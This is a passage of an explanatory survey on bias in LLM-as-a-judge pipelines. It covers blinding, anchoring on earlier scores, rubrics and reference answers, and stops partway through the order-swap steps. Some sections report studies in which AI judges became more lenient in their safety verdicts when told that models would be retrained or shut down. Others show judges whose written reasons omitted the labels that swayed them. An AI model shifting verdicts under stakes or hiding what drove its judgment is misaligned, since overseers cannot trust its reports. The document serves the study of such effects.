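# Reducing Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines: Available Fixes and the Evidence Needed to Adopt Them

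## How an LLM judge pipeline works and where it goes wrong

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using one large language model (LLM), the judge, to score, label or compare the outputs of an AI system. Developers use it for outputs that no simple program can check, such as chatbot replies, which have no single correct wording, because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge pipeline is everything between the output and the decision based on it: the material the judge sees, the prompt, the judge model, the code that turns its reply into a verdict, and the rule for acting on the verdicts. Any of these parts can cause an evaluator-induced distortion, which is a shift in the reported result while the judged output stays the same.

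Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and gave it its first systematic study in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to automate the grading of chat assistants. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay, and collected human votes on the answers. They also ran Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the replies of two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4's judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

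Judges have spread since then largely because they are cheap. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, report spending about 157 US dollars on judging in a study with 60,000 judge replies. Benchmarks still rely on judges, and so do release gates, where a team runs a judge over a fixed set of test questions before each update and holds the update back if the score drops. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends judges for this kind of screening, provided that people also review a sample. Other teams use the judge as a live filter in the running product. *DTScribe* (2026) describes one that catches made-up details in text extraction; it raised accuracy by around 2% and increased processing time from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds. Judges also filter training data and supply the reward in reinforcement learning (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026, *When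 the Judge Should Not Decide*), and nobody has to read the scores in either use.

### One refund answer, from context to decision

Suppose an online shop runs a support bot. A customer who bought boots on sale received them 20 days ago and asks whether she can still get a refund. The shop allows returns within 30 days of delivery for most goods but only 14 days for sale items, so she is too late. The current bot tells her so in one sentence. A new version, which the team is thinking of releasing, gives a warm reply with headings and bullet points on how to send the boots back within 30 days. The new reply looks better but is wrong. The team has a few hundred questions like this one and wants to use an LLM judge to find out which version to release.

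**Context.** A script first gathers what the judge will see: the question, the answer and, if the team included it, the refund policy. If the clause on sale items is missing, the judge has nothing in its input to tell the false deadline from the true one, and 30 days is a plausible refund period. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a fluent, logically connected chain of reasoning that places the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, names Dubai as Qatar's capital and concludes "Dubai". One retrieved document would expose the error about the capital. Unnecessary information can also distort the judgment. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests whether a score changes when the judge is told that someone has refined the answer, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a change in behaviour when the prompt names a well-known model instead of using an anonymous label.

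**Prompt and rubric.** The script then inserts this material into a prompt, ideally with a rubric (written criteria and a scale). Commey gives this example of a bad prompt: "Is Response A or Response B better? Just say A or B." It doesn't define "better", so the judge may give the new bot's tidy headings more weight than the date. Commey would break "accurate" into checks: the retrieved documents support every claim, dates and numbers match the source, and the bot declines to answer when the sources are insufficient. The date check is enough to decide the boots example.

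**The judge call.** At this stage, the model's own preferences and its settings affect the verdict. Han and Kim ran one of their five judges, GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning turned off. It agreed with human votes far less than the others did, and Han and Kim cannot tell whether the model or the setting caused this. Most judges are general-purpose models following a prompt, though *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes a new class of "decision models" that vendors offer for the same work.

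**Parsing.** Code has to turn the judge's reply into a verdict, and a mistake in this step can ruin an evaluation. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a first run produced 190 verdicts of "correct" and none of "incorrect" because the parser searched for the string CORRECT first, and INCORRECT contains it. The researchers caught the bug because a perfect trivia score was impossible for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they would have missed a subtler bug that produced plausible scores.

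A pipeline also needs a rule for unreadable judge replies. In the debate experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the code recorded an unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened. If the shop's new bot always supplies answer A, each of these replies counts in its favour. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) instead counts an unreadable verdict as a failure of the tested model. That rule did not affect its results because all 72,620 replies were readable, but *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports parse failures of about 24% for a judge with a very small reasoning budget.

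**Aggregation.** The pipeline combines a few hundred verdicts into a single pass rate, mean score or win rate. The team must decide how to handle ties and disagreements. Han and Kim judge each pair in both orders and record a tie unless the same system wins twice. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses three judges and sends any case on which they disagree to a fourth model. An unbalanced design can distort the result. In the MT-Bench data that *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses, answers shown second had an advantage, and Claude-v1's answers were shown second far more often than first. A plain win rate therefore counts some of that position advantage as better performance by Claude-v1.

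**Decision.** In the last step, the shop releases the new bot or keeps the old one. A rule like "ship whichever version scores higher" treats a half-point difference the same as a twenty-point one. The outcome also depends a good deal on how much of the decision is left to the judge. In a small, 30-question test by Zhang and colleagues, a judge choosing freely among four candidate answers did 10 points worse than a simple majority vote among those candidates.

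### Pairwise and pointwise judging, and the named biases

The shop can use pairwise or pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the judge sees both bots' answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and gives it a score or a label such as pass or fail. Either format can include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues noted that pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (nine systems make 36 pairs). They also noted that pointwise judging may miss small differences between answers, and that its scores tend to shift more when the judge model changes.

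Several common distortions have names. *Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. *Length bias*, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers, and *style bias* is a preference for certain formatting or tone, both regardless of content. *Self-preference* is a tendency to favour outputs from the judge's own model or model family more than their quality warrants. Self-preference is hard to establish because a judge that ranks its own family first may be right. Zheng and colleagues found that some judges favoured their own answers more than humans did, but did not call this a bias because they could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

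One way round this is to build pairs on which "tie" is the right verdict. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, does so and defines a signed score for each bias:

b = P(judge prefers the target) − P(judge prefers the other answer)

For length bias, the target is the longer answer. If a judge picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 such pairs, picks the shorter in 10 and declares a tie in 10, then b = 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. Zero means no net preference, and a negative value means the judge favours the shorter answer.

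Pointwise judges can also be too lenient. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a different paper from Soumik's of the same title, modelled the verdicts in which judges did not follow the reference standard. It estimated that Llama 2 70B answered "correct" in 99% of its own such verdicts.

### Sensitivity, specificity and Cohen's kappa

One accuracy figure is not enough for a pass-or-fail judge because it doesn't show whether the judge is lenient. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works through an example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half of a bot's answers are acceptable, this judge passes 45% of all answers correctly and 15% incorrectly, for a pass rate of 60%. If 90% are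 acceptable, the pass rate is 81% plus 3%, or 84%. The judge therefore overrates the weaker bot and underrates the stronger one, which shrinks a true gap of 40 points to 24. The stronger bot still scores higher as long as the judge's two error rates are the same for both bots.

Raw agreement with human labels has a different weakness: a judge can earn a lot of it by luck. Say that people find 90 of 100 refund answers acceptable. A judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

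κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1. For the judge that passes everything, p_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ = 0.

Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. They describe MT-Bench as having three balanced labels, which would put chance agreement at about a third and kappa near 0.78. But their raw agreement excludes items that humans called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. Anyone comparing the two numbers should first check that both cover the same items.

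Both measures also treat human judgments as the standard, but those judgments can be wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points to human annotators' own biases, such as deference to apparent authority. Han and Kim found a median kappa of only 0.22 across their five judges, but their reference for each comparison was one Arena user's vote, so some of the disagreement must be noise in the human votes. The refund deadline is an easier case because the policy determines the correct answer.

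### Noise, constant bias and bias that differs between systems

The kind of error determines how much this matters to the shop. The shop wants the better bot, but only if its pass rate reaches 80%. The pass rates below are invented for illustration.

| | Current bot | New bot | What the team would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human grading | 82% | 78% | Keep the current bot |
| Random noise, 100 answers each | 82% ± 4 | 78% ± 4 | Too close to call |
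| Constant bias of +6 points | 88% | 84% | Right order, but the new bot clears a bar it should miss |
| Bonus of +8 points for formatting, new bot only | 82% | 86% | Ship the wrong bot |

Random noise comes from the choice of test questions, chance variation in the bots' answers, and the judge itself. When Han and Kim ran 500 comparisons three times each, the share with the same verdict every time ranged from 81% to 100%, depending on the judge. This noise averages out over more answers, so the standard error of about 4 points in the table falls to about 1 point with 1,600 answers per bot.

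Bias does not shrink that way. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, split the variance of a benchmark score into parts, for n questions, m answers to each question and K judges:

Var(score) = σ²_question/n + σ²_answer/(nm) + σ²_residual/(nmK) + V_judge

V_judge, the part due to some judges being stricter than others, depends only on how many judges the team draws from its panel, so adding questions does not reduce it. Their model measures each judge against the panel's average, so it cannot reveal a bias that all the judges share. Repeating the same judge call does not reveal bias either. Norman and colleagues found two judges that reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly but still had a marked position bias.

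A bias that shifts every system's score equally can change which systems pass a fixed threshold, but it doesn't change their ranking. Rankings go wrong when the bias differs between systems. This often happens because the judge applies the same preference to every system, but the systems differ in the trait that triggers it. For example, a preference for headings raises the scores only of systems that use them. Zhu and colleagues had five models judge one another on MT-Bench, and three different models took first place depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B ranked last by consensus but tied for first when it was the judge.

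Han and Kim found something similar when they compared five LLM judges with human votes on nine systems. Agreement between the judges' rankings and the human ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means identical orders and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. For three of the five judges, samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair did not settle on the human preference in 26% to 70% of the pairs. Han and Kim acknowledge that with only nine systems, the rankings alone cannot separate bias from random error. Their breakdown by provider is better evidence of bias, because it shows that each judge favoured particular companies' models more than the human voters did.

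### Lightweight fixes, statistical corrections and audits

A lightweight fix changes the prompt, the context, the order of the answers or the number of judge calls, and needs no new human labels to run. In Soumik's list, adding a rubric or asking for chain of thought (written step-by-step reasoning before the verdict) still takes one call. An order swap, which judges each pair twice with the answers exchanged and keeps only verdicts that agree, takes two calls, and a majority vote over three runs of the same judge takes three. These fixes act on individual verdicts, so they can help a live filter as well as a benchmark. But each has a limited target. For example, an order swap addresses position bias but not the effect of the new bot's headings.

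A statistical correction adjusts the summary figure without changing individual verdicts. The team has people grade a sample that the judge has also graded, uses it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and then calculates the likely true pass rate from the reported one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most pipelines skip this step and either take the judge's output as truth or apply rules of thumb such as repeated prompting, without modelling how often the judge errs. A correction can fix the shop's estimate of its bot's pass rate, but the team still won't know which of the passed answers contain a false deadline.

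An audit is a planned test of the judge against human labels, known answers and controlled edits. The shop could take answers with a correct deadline, change only the number of days, and count how often the judge detects the error. It could also add headings to a correct one-line answer and see whether the score rises. It would keep the raw replies and parser logs, because Yang and colleagues could not interpret their debate results without these records. An audit doesn't change any scores, but the shop can use it to find out whether it faces noise, a constant bias or a bias towards one of its bots, and so which remedy is worth adopting.

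## Controlling what the judge is shown

Deleting a line from the prompt is often the easiest fix for a judge pipeline. Suppose the shop's script sends the judge its whole record of each refund answer. The record holds the customer's question, the bot's answer and the refund policy, along with the name of the bot version, the score from an earlier judge call, the number of attempts so far and a note that the results will decide next week's release. The judge needs only the first three to work out whether the customer can still return her boots. The other entries are irrelevant because sale items have a 14-day limit whichever bot wrote the answer.

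*Blinding* means removing from the judge's context anything irrelevant to the quality of the output. The term comes from clinical trials, where clinicians who assess patients often do not know who received the treatment, because their expectations could affect the assessment.

Even a capable model may not ignore extra entries left in its input. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested this with a very trivial entry, the filename. He asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed. It was either neutral or attributed the document to Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge scored each combination of document and filename 152 times.

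The average effects were small, typically 0.1 to 0.2 points, but effects on single documents were larger. Sonnet's scores for one book extract differed by 0.85 points between filenames, which is 44% of the gap between the documents it rated best and worst. The direction also depended on the document. Gemini scored an exam answer 0.24 points higher under "Chen" than under "Sergey" but the book extract 0.35 points lower, so the two names' averages across all four documents were almost equal. Most of this variation would average out in a benchmark with many documents, but not in a gate that uses one document at a time.

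Popov had to put the filename in the text of the prompt because the service he used dropped the names of uploaded files. In a small trial with real uploads, both the scores and the effect of the label changed, so the exact numbers may not hold in other set-ups. His suggested remedy, scrambling the metadata before judging, doesn't depend on those numbers.

### A score left over from an earlier round

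Many pipelines judge the same piece of work more than once. The shop's bot might draft an answer, receive a score, then revise and resubmit the answer if the score is too low. If the template keeps the old score, the judge reads it before scoring the new version.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured the effect of that leftover score. They wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering, and had GPT-5.2 produce one competent but unexceptional answer to each. Eight judges scored these fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three prompt conditions:

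- no metadata, only the task, the answer and the rubric;
- a note that the answer was a revision;
- the revision note plus an attempt number and a prior score.

The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, condition and temperature (a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary, tested at four levels). Of these 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

The prior score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text, but nothing in the prompt indicated this. It was always below the pass mark because the experiment imitates a workflow in which only failing answers come back for another round. The table compares results with full metadata and with no metadata.

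| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.19 |

The 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero for all of the eight judges except Llama 3.1 8B. The two increases in acceptance are not statistically distinguishable from no change. A team that runs a gate should look at the acceptance column, because a small shift in score can change the acceptance rate a lot when many answers sit near the pass mark. Gemma's mean score fell about a quarter as much as DeepSeek-R1's, yet its acceptance rate fell further.

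The intervals reflect the uncertainty from using only 20 texts, because Kapetanovic and colleagues computed them by resampling the texts rather than the individual calls. A hundred calls about one summary give a precise estimate of its score but don't show how the judge would score another summary. The effect also varied by type of task, with scores falling by about 0.3 points on average in creative writing, question answering and summarisation, but by only 0.05 in code review.

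It is less clear which part of the metadata lowers the scores. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave a mean score of 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with all the metadata. Scores were almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the effect seemed to come from the metadata's presence rather than the prior score's value. However, the researchers chose this text because it showed a strong effect. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the prior score, because the full metadata adds an attempt number and no condition replaced the prior score with an irrelevant number. A team that plans to delete the whole block doesn't need to know which part is responsible. The experiment also didn't test high prior scores, which might raise the judge's scores.

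The same researchers then used 441 human-labelled messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. The labels were compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had got 219 of the messages right and 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 judged all 441 again, either with no metadata or with a wrong label presented as the earlier verdict. The wrong label was the classifier's own for the 222 messages it had misclassified, and was chosen at random for the other 219.

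GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of the classifier's errors without metadata, but 11.26% when the prompt showed the wrong label. On messages the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% without metadata to 68.49% when the prompt supplied a wrong label. It switched to that wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without metadata.

This is a harsh test because the supplied label was always wrong. In a live pipeline some earlier labels are right, and a judge that relies on them would get those cases right too, though for a bad reason. The experiment therefore measures the harm done when the earlier verdict is wrong, not the net effect on accuracy. But the usual reason for a second judgment is to catch mistakes in the first, and the loss appeared in cases where the first was mistaken.

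### Asking the judge to ignore the metadata

Some teams can't easily delete the block, perhaps because another team owns the template. They might instead add a sentence telling the judge to disregard it. They might also use chain of thought, on the theory that a judge that works through the rubric step by step will be less influenced by the old score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning and a chain-of-thought prompt on a single summarisation text, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The warning told the judge to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The chain-of-thought prompt asked it to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence from the answer, before giving a score. They ran each prompt 100 times without metadata and 100 times at each of four prior scores between 1.0 and 3.9.

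| Prompt | Mean score without metadata | Mean score with metadata | Shift | Change per extra point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.267 |
| Chain of thought | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Chain of thought increased the shift by nearly half. The warning left the shift about the same, but there are two ways a careless test could have made the warning look effective.

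One way to test the warning is to vary the prior score and see whether the result follows it. With the warning in place, a prior score of 1.0 led to about the same result as one of 3.9, but all of these results were still almost half a point below the score the same text received without metadata. Another way is to leave the metadata in and compare scores before and after adding the warning. The mean rises from 3.82 to 4.04, which takes it over the pass mark. But the warning also raised the score of the text without metadata, from 4.25 to 4.50, so it raised GPT-4.1's scores in general and did not close the gap. To see this, a team has to run all four combinations, with and without the metadata and with and without the warning.

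The warning did better on the compliance messages. On the 219 that the old classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1 with the warning scored 74.43% both with and without the wrong label shown. The estimated loss was therefore zero, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5 points to a gain of almost 5. With chain of thought, accuracy fell from 68.04% to 62.56% when the wrong label was shown.

The warning did not fully offset the effect of the metadata on the other 222 messages, where the judge had to correct a wrong label. With the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected 29.73% of the errors when it couldn't see the wrong label and 22.52% when it could. The combined results for all 441 messages are a fairer measure of the warning. Showing the metadata reduced GPT-4.1's correct verdicts by 40 under the unchanged prompt (from 215 to 175) and by 16 with the warning (from 229 to 213).

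With the same judge, the same warning removed more than half of the damage on one task and none of it on another. The results don't explain the difference. The tasks differ in the kind of verdict, the material and whether the supplied verdict was a number or a label, and the summarisation result comes from one text. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend neither fix for general use, which seems right. A team that has to keep the metadata should test a warning on its own judge and task.

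Deleting the metadata is better where possible. On the 219 messages, GPT-4.1 scored 76.26% with neither metadata nor warning and 74.43% with both. The difference is four messages, too few to show that deletion is more accurate. But deletion shortens the prompt and leaves nothing for the judge to disregard, while the warning made each call about 6% longer in tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and chain of thought made it about 18% longer.

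### Telling the judge what its verdict will do

The note about next week's release is a different kind of distraction because it describes the consequences of the verdict without giving an opinion on the answer. Teams add such notes to make the judge more careful, or leave them in after copying the prompt from an internal document.

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's verdicts change when the prompt describes their consequences for the judged model. They collected 1,520 responses to questions from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench. The responses were split equally among safe and helpful answers, subtly harmful or flawed answers, refusals, and plainly harmful answers. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each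 judge labelled every response as safe or unsafe.

In the baseline condition, the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes the material) was one neutral line. The other conditions added a statement that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users. Gupta and colleagues expected the threats to make the judges lenient and the mention of wide deployment to make them strict.

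All three statements came out lenient on average. Across the two safety benchmarks, the mean share of responses that a judge labelled unsafe fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the statement. The largest fall on these benchmarks was for DeepSeek-R1 on the subtly harmful HarmBench responses. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe in the baseline and 23.3% after the statement about deployment. (One passage of the paper attributes this fall to the threat of shutdown, but under that threat the rate was 30.8%.)

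The statistical evidence for general leniency is weaker than Gupta and colleagues report. They divide the safety results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, benchmark, kind of response and statement. They count 58 cells as lenient and report that this many would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. But their count includes cells in which nothing changed. A recount from their full tables shows that judges became more lenient in 46 cells, did not change in 10 and became stricter in 16, so even counting the unchanged cells as lenient gives 56, not 58. In six of the ten unchanged cells, Qwen had labelled none of the refusals unsafe to begin with, so it could not become more lenient.

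Excluding cells with no change, 46 of 62 moved towards leniency. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the cells were independent, because all three statements share one baseline run over the same responses. If a judge flagged a few too many responses in that run, all three comparisons would look lenient. The results also differ by benchmark. On HarmBench, 30 cells moved towards leniency and 3 away from it, while on WildGuard the split was nearly even, at 16 to 13. The 72 cells exclude MT-Bench, where DeepSeek-V3 labelled 4 to 11 points *more* of the refusals unsafe after reading the statements.

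It is also unclear whether the consequences caused the shift. Every statement appeared under a heading that marked it as important context, and no condition added an official-sounding sentence of similar length with nothing at stake. The deployment result could be an effect of any such addition. Gupta and colleagues favor the explanation that training has made these models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high, but the data are consistent with both explanations.

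Some of the lost "unsafe" labels had been wrong, since Qwen's false-alarm rate on safe HarmBench responses fell from 10.0% to 7.3%. The statement seems to have raised the judge's threshold for labeling a response "unsafe", which reduced errors on safe responses but increased them on harmful ones.

There is decent evidence that such statements can change verdicts on borderline material, but only weak evidence that they make judges lenient everywhere. That is enough for the shop to justify removing the release note, because the note contains nothing about refunds and removing it does no harm even if its effect turns out to be small.

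### Why the judge's explanation won't reveal the problem

Reading the judge's reasoning may not reveal these effects. Gupta and colleagues searched for signs of the stakes in the 4,560 reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after being shown one of the three statements. They found none and concluded that this kind of oversight cannot detect the effect.

The search used keywords such as "retrain", "decommission" and "my score", so it would have missed a judge that expressed the same thought in other words. The list also included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", ordinary words that would probably appear occasionally in thousands of texts about harmful requests, whatever the judge thought about the stakes. Since the search found no matches at all, it may not have processed the reasoning correctly. Running it on a text with a planted keyword would show whether it works.

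In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the same conclusion. They gave six older judge models 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories, and attached an invented label to each response, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "a long time ago (in 1950)". They then swapped the labels and measured how much more often a judge chose the same response when it had the favourable label than when it had the other one. They also asked for a short reason with each verdict.

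On the factual pairs, the date labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 points, but its reasons never mentioned the date. On the stories, the labels moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, again without a mention. These zeros are informative because the same count found the date mentioned in 57% of Qwen3-235B's reasons on the factual pairs and 46% of Gemma 3 27B's. Although these two models often mentioned the date, the labels still moved their choices by 32 and 37 points.

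Not every label swayed these judges: labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect, between −6 and +8 points. The judges also wrote their reasons after the verdict, so the reasons justify the choice rather than record how the judges reached it. A reader of the explanations will therefore miss much of the effect of labels, but changing the label and judging the same text again does show it.

### Messages from other agents

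Some entries, such as the record of a discussion between models, contain both evidence and distraction. In a multi-agent system, several models work on one task and read each other's answers before one of them gives a final reply. If the shop's support bot worked this way, its designers would have to decide whether to show the judge the discussion as well as the reply.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separates two effects that are easy to confuse when the judge sees the discussion that came before an answer. Reading the discussion may change the model's answer, and it may also change how a judge rates that answer. The researchers had a model answer a question in one to three sentences, showed it six messages from named "people", and had it answer again. The six messages all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were split evenly. Judges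 then rated the same final answer from 1 to 5 twice, once seeing only the question and the answer (blind) and once also seeing the six messages (informed). The questions came from three benchmarks with known answers, 500 from each. Four small open-weight models served as both answering models and judges. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini were added as judges on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

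The messages changed the answers. On TruthfulQA, a separate classifier estimated how strongly each final answer supported the chosen wrong claim. The average estimate was 14.2% when the model answered again on its own and 32.6% after six wrong messages.

To measure the effect on the judges, Guerra and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the judge's underlying score μ for an answer is

μ = α(θ − β) + γd

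θ is the quality of the answer, β is how severe the judge is, and α is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only to informed ratings, where d is +1 if all the messages were correct, 0 if they were split and −1 if all were wrong. The model then converts μ into a rating from 1 to 5. A judge with a positive γ rates the same answer higher when the messages are all correct and lower when they are all wrong. A negative γ has the opposite effect.

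The sign of γ differed between judges. On TruthfulQA, γ was +0.64 for Mistral 7B, but −0.33 for Gemma 2 9B, −0.24 for Llama 3.1 8B, −0.17 for GPT-5.4-mini and −0.10 for GPT-4o. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was near zero on TruthfulQA and positive on the other two benchmarks. These values are in units of the model's internal scale, not rating points. The two GPT values come from separate fits, so only their signs are comparable with the others.

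The formula accounts for what the messages claimed but not for whether the judged answer agreed with them, so a positive γ is not evidence that Mistral learned something from the correct messages. If a bot gives the correct deadline although all six colleagues got it wrong, the formula predicts that a judge with a positive γ will mark its answer down along with the answers that repeated the error. A γ near zero doesn't rule out bias either, because the formula has no term for a judge that becomes harsher whenever any discussion is visible, whatever its content.

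Showing the judge the discussion causes a problem when the shop compares a bot that works alone with one that consults colleagues. If the judge doesn't see the discussion, a difference in ratings comes from the answers. If it does, Mistral's ratings would exaggerate the damage that wrong colleagues do and Gemma's would understate it, so no fixed adjustment could correct both. Real discussions may affect judges differently from these six scripted messages, and most of the judges here are small. But a judge of any size that sees the discussion for only one bot is grading the two under different conditions.

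### Context that helps: reference answers

However, a judge with less context may judge worse, as it would without the refund policy. A discussion between agents may also contain information the judge needs, such as the delivery date or a quotation from the policy. Prior scores can be useful too. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which seeing earlier scores helped human raters with noisy judgment to calibrate. Their own experiment used random scores, so it did not test the effect of accurate ones.

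In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, judges distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better when the prompt included a reference answer, which is a known correct answer for comparison. To check their rating scale, the researchers had the four open-weight judges rate the benchmark's correct answer and a wrong answer to each of the 1,500 questions, once without the reference and once with it. The judges gave correct answers a high rating (4 or 5) 73.3% of the time without the reference and 97.5% of the time with it. The mean rating of correct answers rose from 3.91 to 4.90 and that of wrong answers fell from 2.32 to 1.60, widening the gap from 1.59 to 3.30 points.

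The 97.5% figure overstates how well the method works. The "correct answer" that the judges rated seems to have been the same text as the reference, so they only had to notice that the two matched. The instructions also changed, from rating truthfulness to rating consistency with the reference. The wrong answers are a fairer test because a judge can't pass it by spotting a copy. The reference lowered their mean rating by 0.7 points. The benefit for a real answer, which may be half right or right in different words, probably lies between these two results. The judges were also small models, which are more likely than large ones to lack the knowledge that the reference supplies.

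A reference answer is unreliable if its source is wrong or out of date. If the shop's reference still gives last year's deadline, the judge will consistently fail correct answers. A narrow reference can also lead the judge to penalise an answer that solves the customer's problem in another way, such as by offering an exchange. For the refund bot, the policy clause itself may be the better choice because it contains the rule without prescribing a reply, though someone still has to check that it is the current version.

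Blinding and reference answers therefore don't conflict. The judge should see everything a careful person would need to apply the rubric, and much of a typical record isn't needed for that.

### Keep, remove or test

Most fields can be sorted by whether changing the field, while the judged output stays the same, could change the correct verdict. Fields that could, such as the refund policy, should stay, and those that never could should be removed. Some fields combine real evidence with a hint about status, popularity or an earlier verdict, and a team should test those before deciding. The shop's fields might be sorted as follows.

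| Field | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's question, delivery date, current refund policy | Keep | A different date or policy could make the answer wrong |
| Reference answer that staff have checked | Keep | It contains the correct deadline |
| Bot version, filename, author | Remove | The deadline is the same whoever wrote the answer |
| Earlier score, attempt number | Remove | The present answer is right or wrong regardless of them |
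| Note about the coming release | Remove | It concerns the use of the verdict, not the answer |
| Comments from an earlier reviewer | Test | They may point to a real error, but they also reveal a verdict |
| Discussion between agents | Test | It may contain order details, but also shows which answer most agents backed |

Which group a field belongs in can depend on the rubric. If the shop wants to know whether a revision fixed the fault a reviewer found, the judge needs the reviewer's comment but still doesn't need the old score. The relevance of a date also depends on the task. The 1950 label in the study by Marioriyad and colleagues shouldn't affect the verdict on a short story, but it could be a fair reason to doubt a factual explanation. The date would be essential for judging a refund answer written before the policy changed.

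Many of the fields to test can be split. For example, the script could pass on the delivery date and the policy clause from the agents' discussion but leave out the names and the tally of opinions. If a field can't be split, the team can have the judge score the same outputs with and without it. A difference in scores shows that the field affects the judge, but not whether it makes the verdicts more accurate. To learn that, the team needs outputs with known correct verdicts, such as the labelled compliance messages.

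Blinding also can't hide identifying clues in the output itself, such as a bot's mention of its own name or a model's recognisable habits of style. In a second study, with 90 texts written by LLMs, Popov found that even under a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored texts from their own families higher than expected, by 0.34 and 0.55 points out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts lower.

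The script is safer if it lists the fields that may enter the prompt rather than the ones that may not. Records tend to gain fields over time, and a script that lists only exclusions would send each new field to the judge. The shop can store the bot version, attempt number and earlier scores under an ID and attach them after the verdict, since it will need them to compare the two bots.

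## Swapping the order, asking for reasoning and using a rubric

Once the script sends the judge only what it needs, the team still has to decide how to ask for the verdict. It can start with a prompt that only asks which answer is better, then run it twice with the answers swapped, ask for reasoning before the verdict, add a rubric, or do all three. But the same change can help one judge and harm another, and swapping the order can raise agreement with people on one dataset and lower it on the next.

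### The procedures and their cost in calls

An order swap takes two calls per pair:

1. Show the judge the current bot's answer as A and the new bot's as B, and record the verdict.
2. Make a separate call with the two answers exchanged.
3. Translate the second verdict back, so that "A" now counts for the new bot.
4. Keep the verdict if both calls chose the same bot. Otherwise record a tie.

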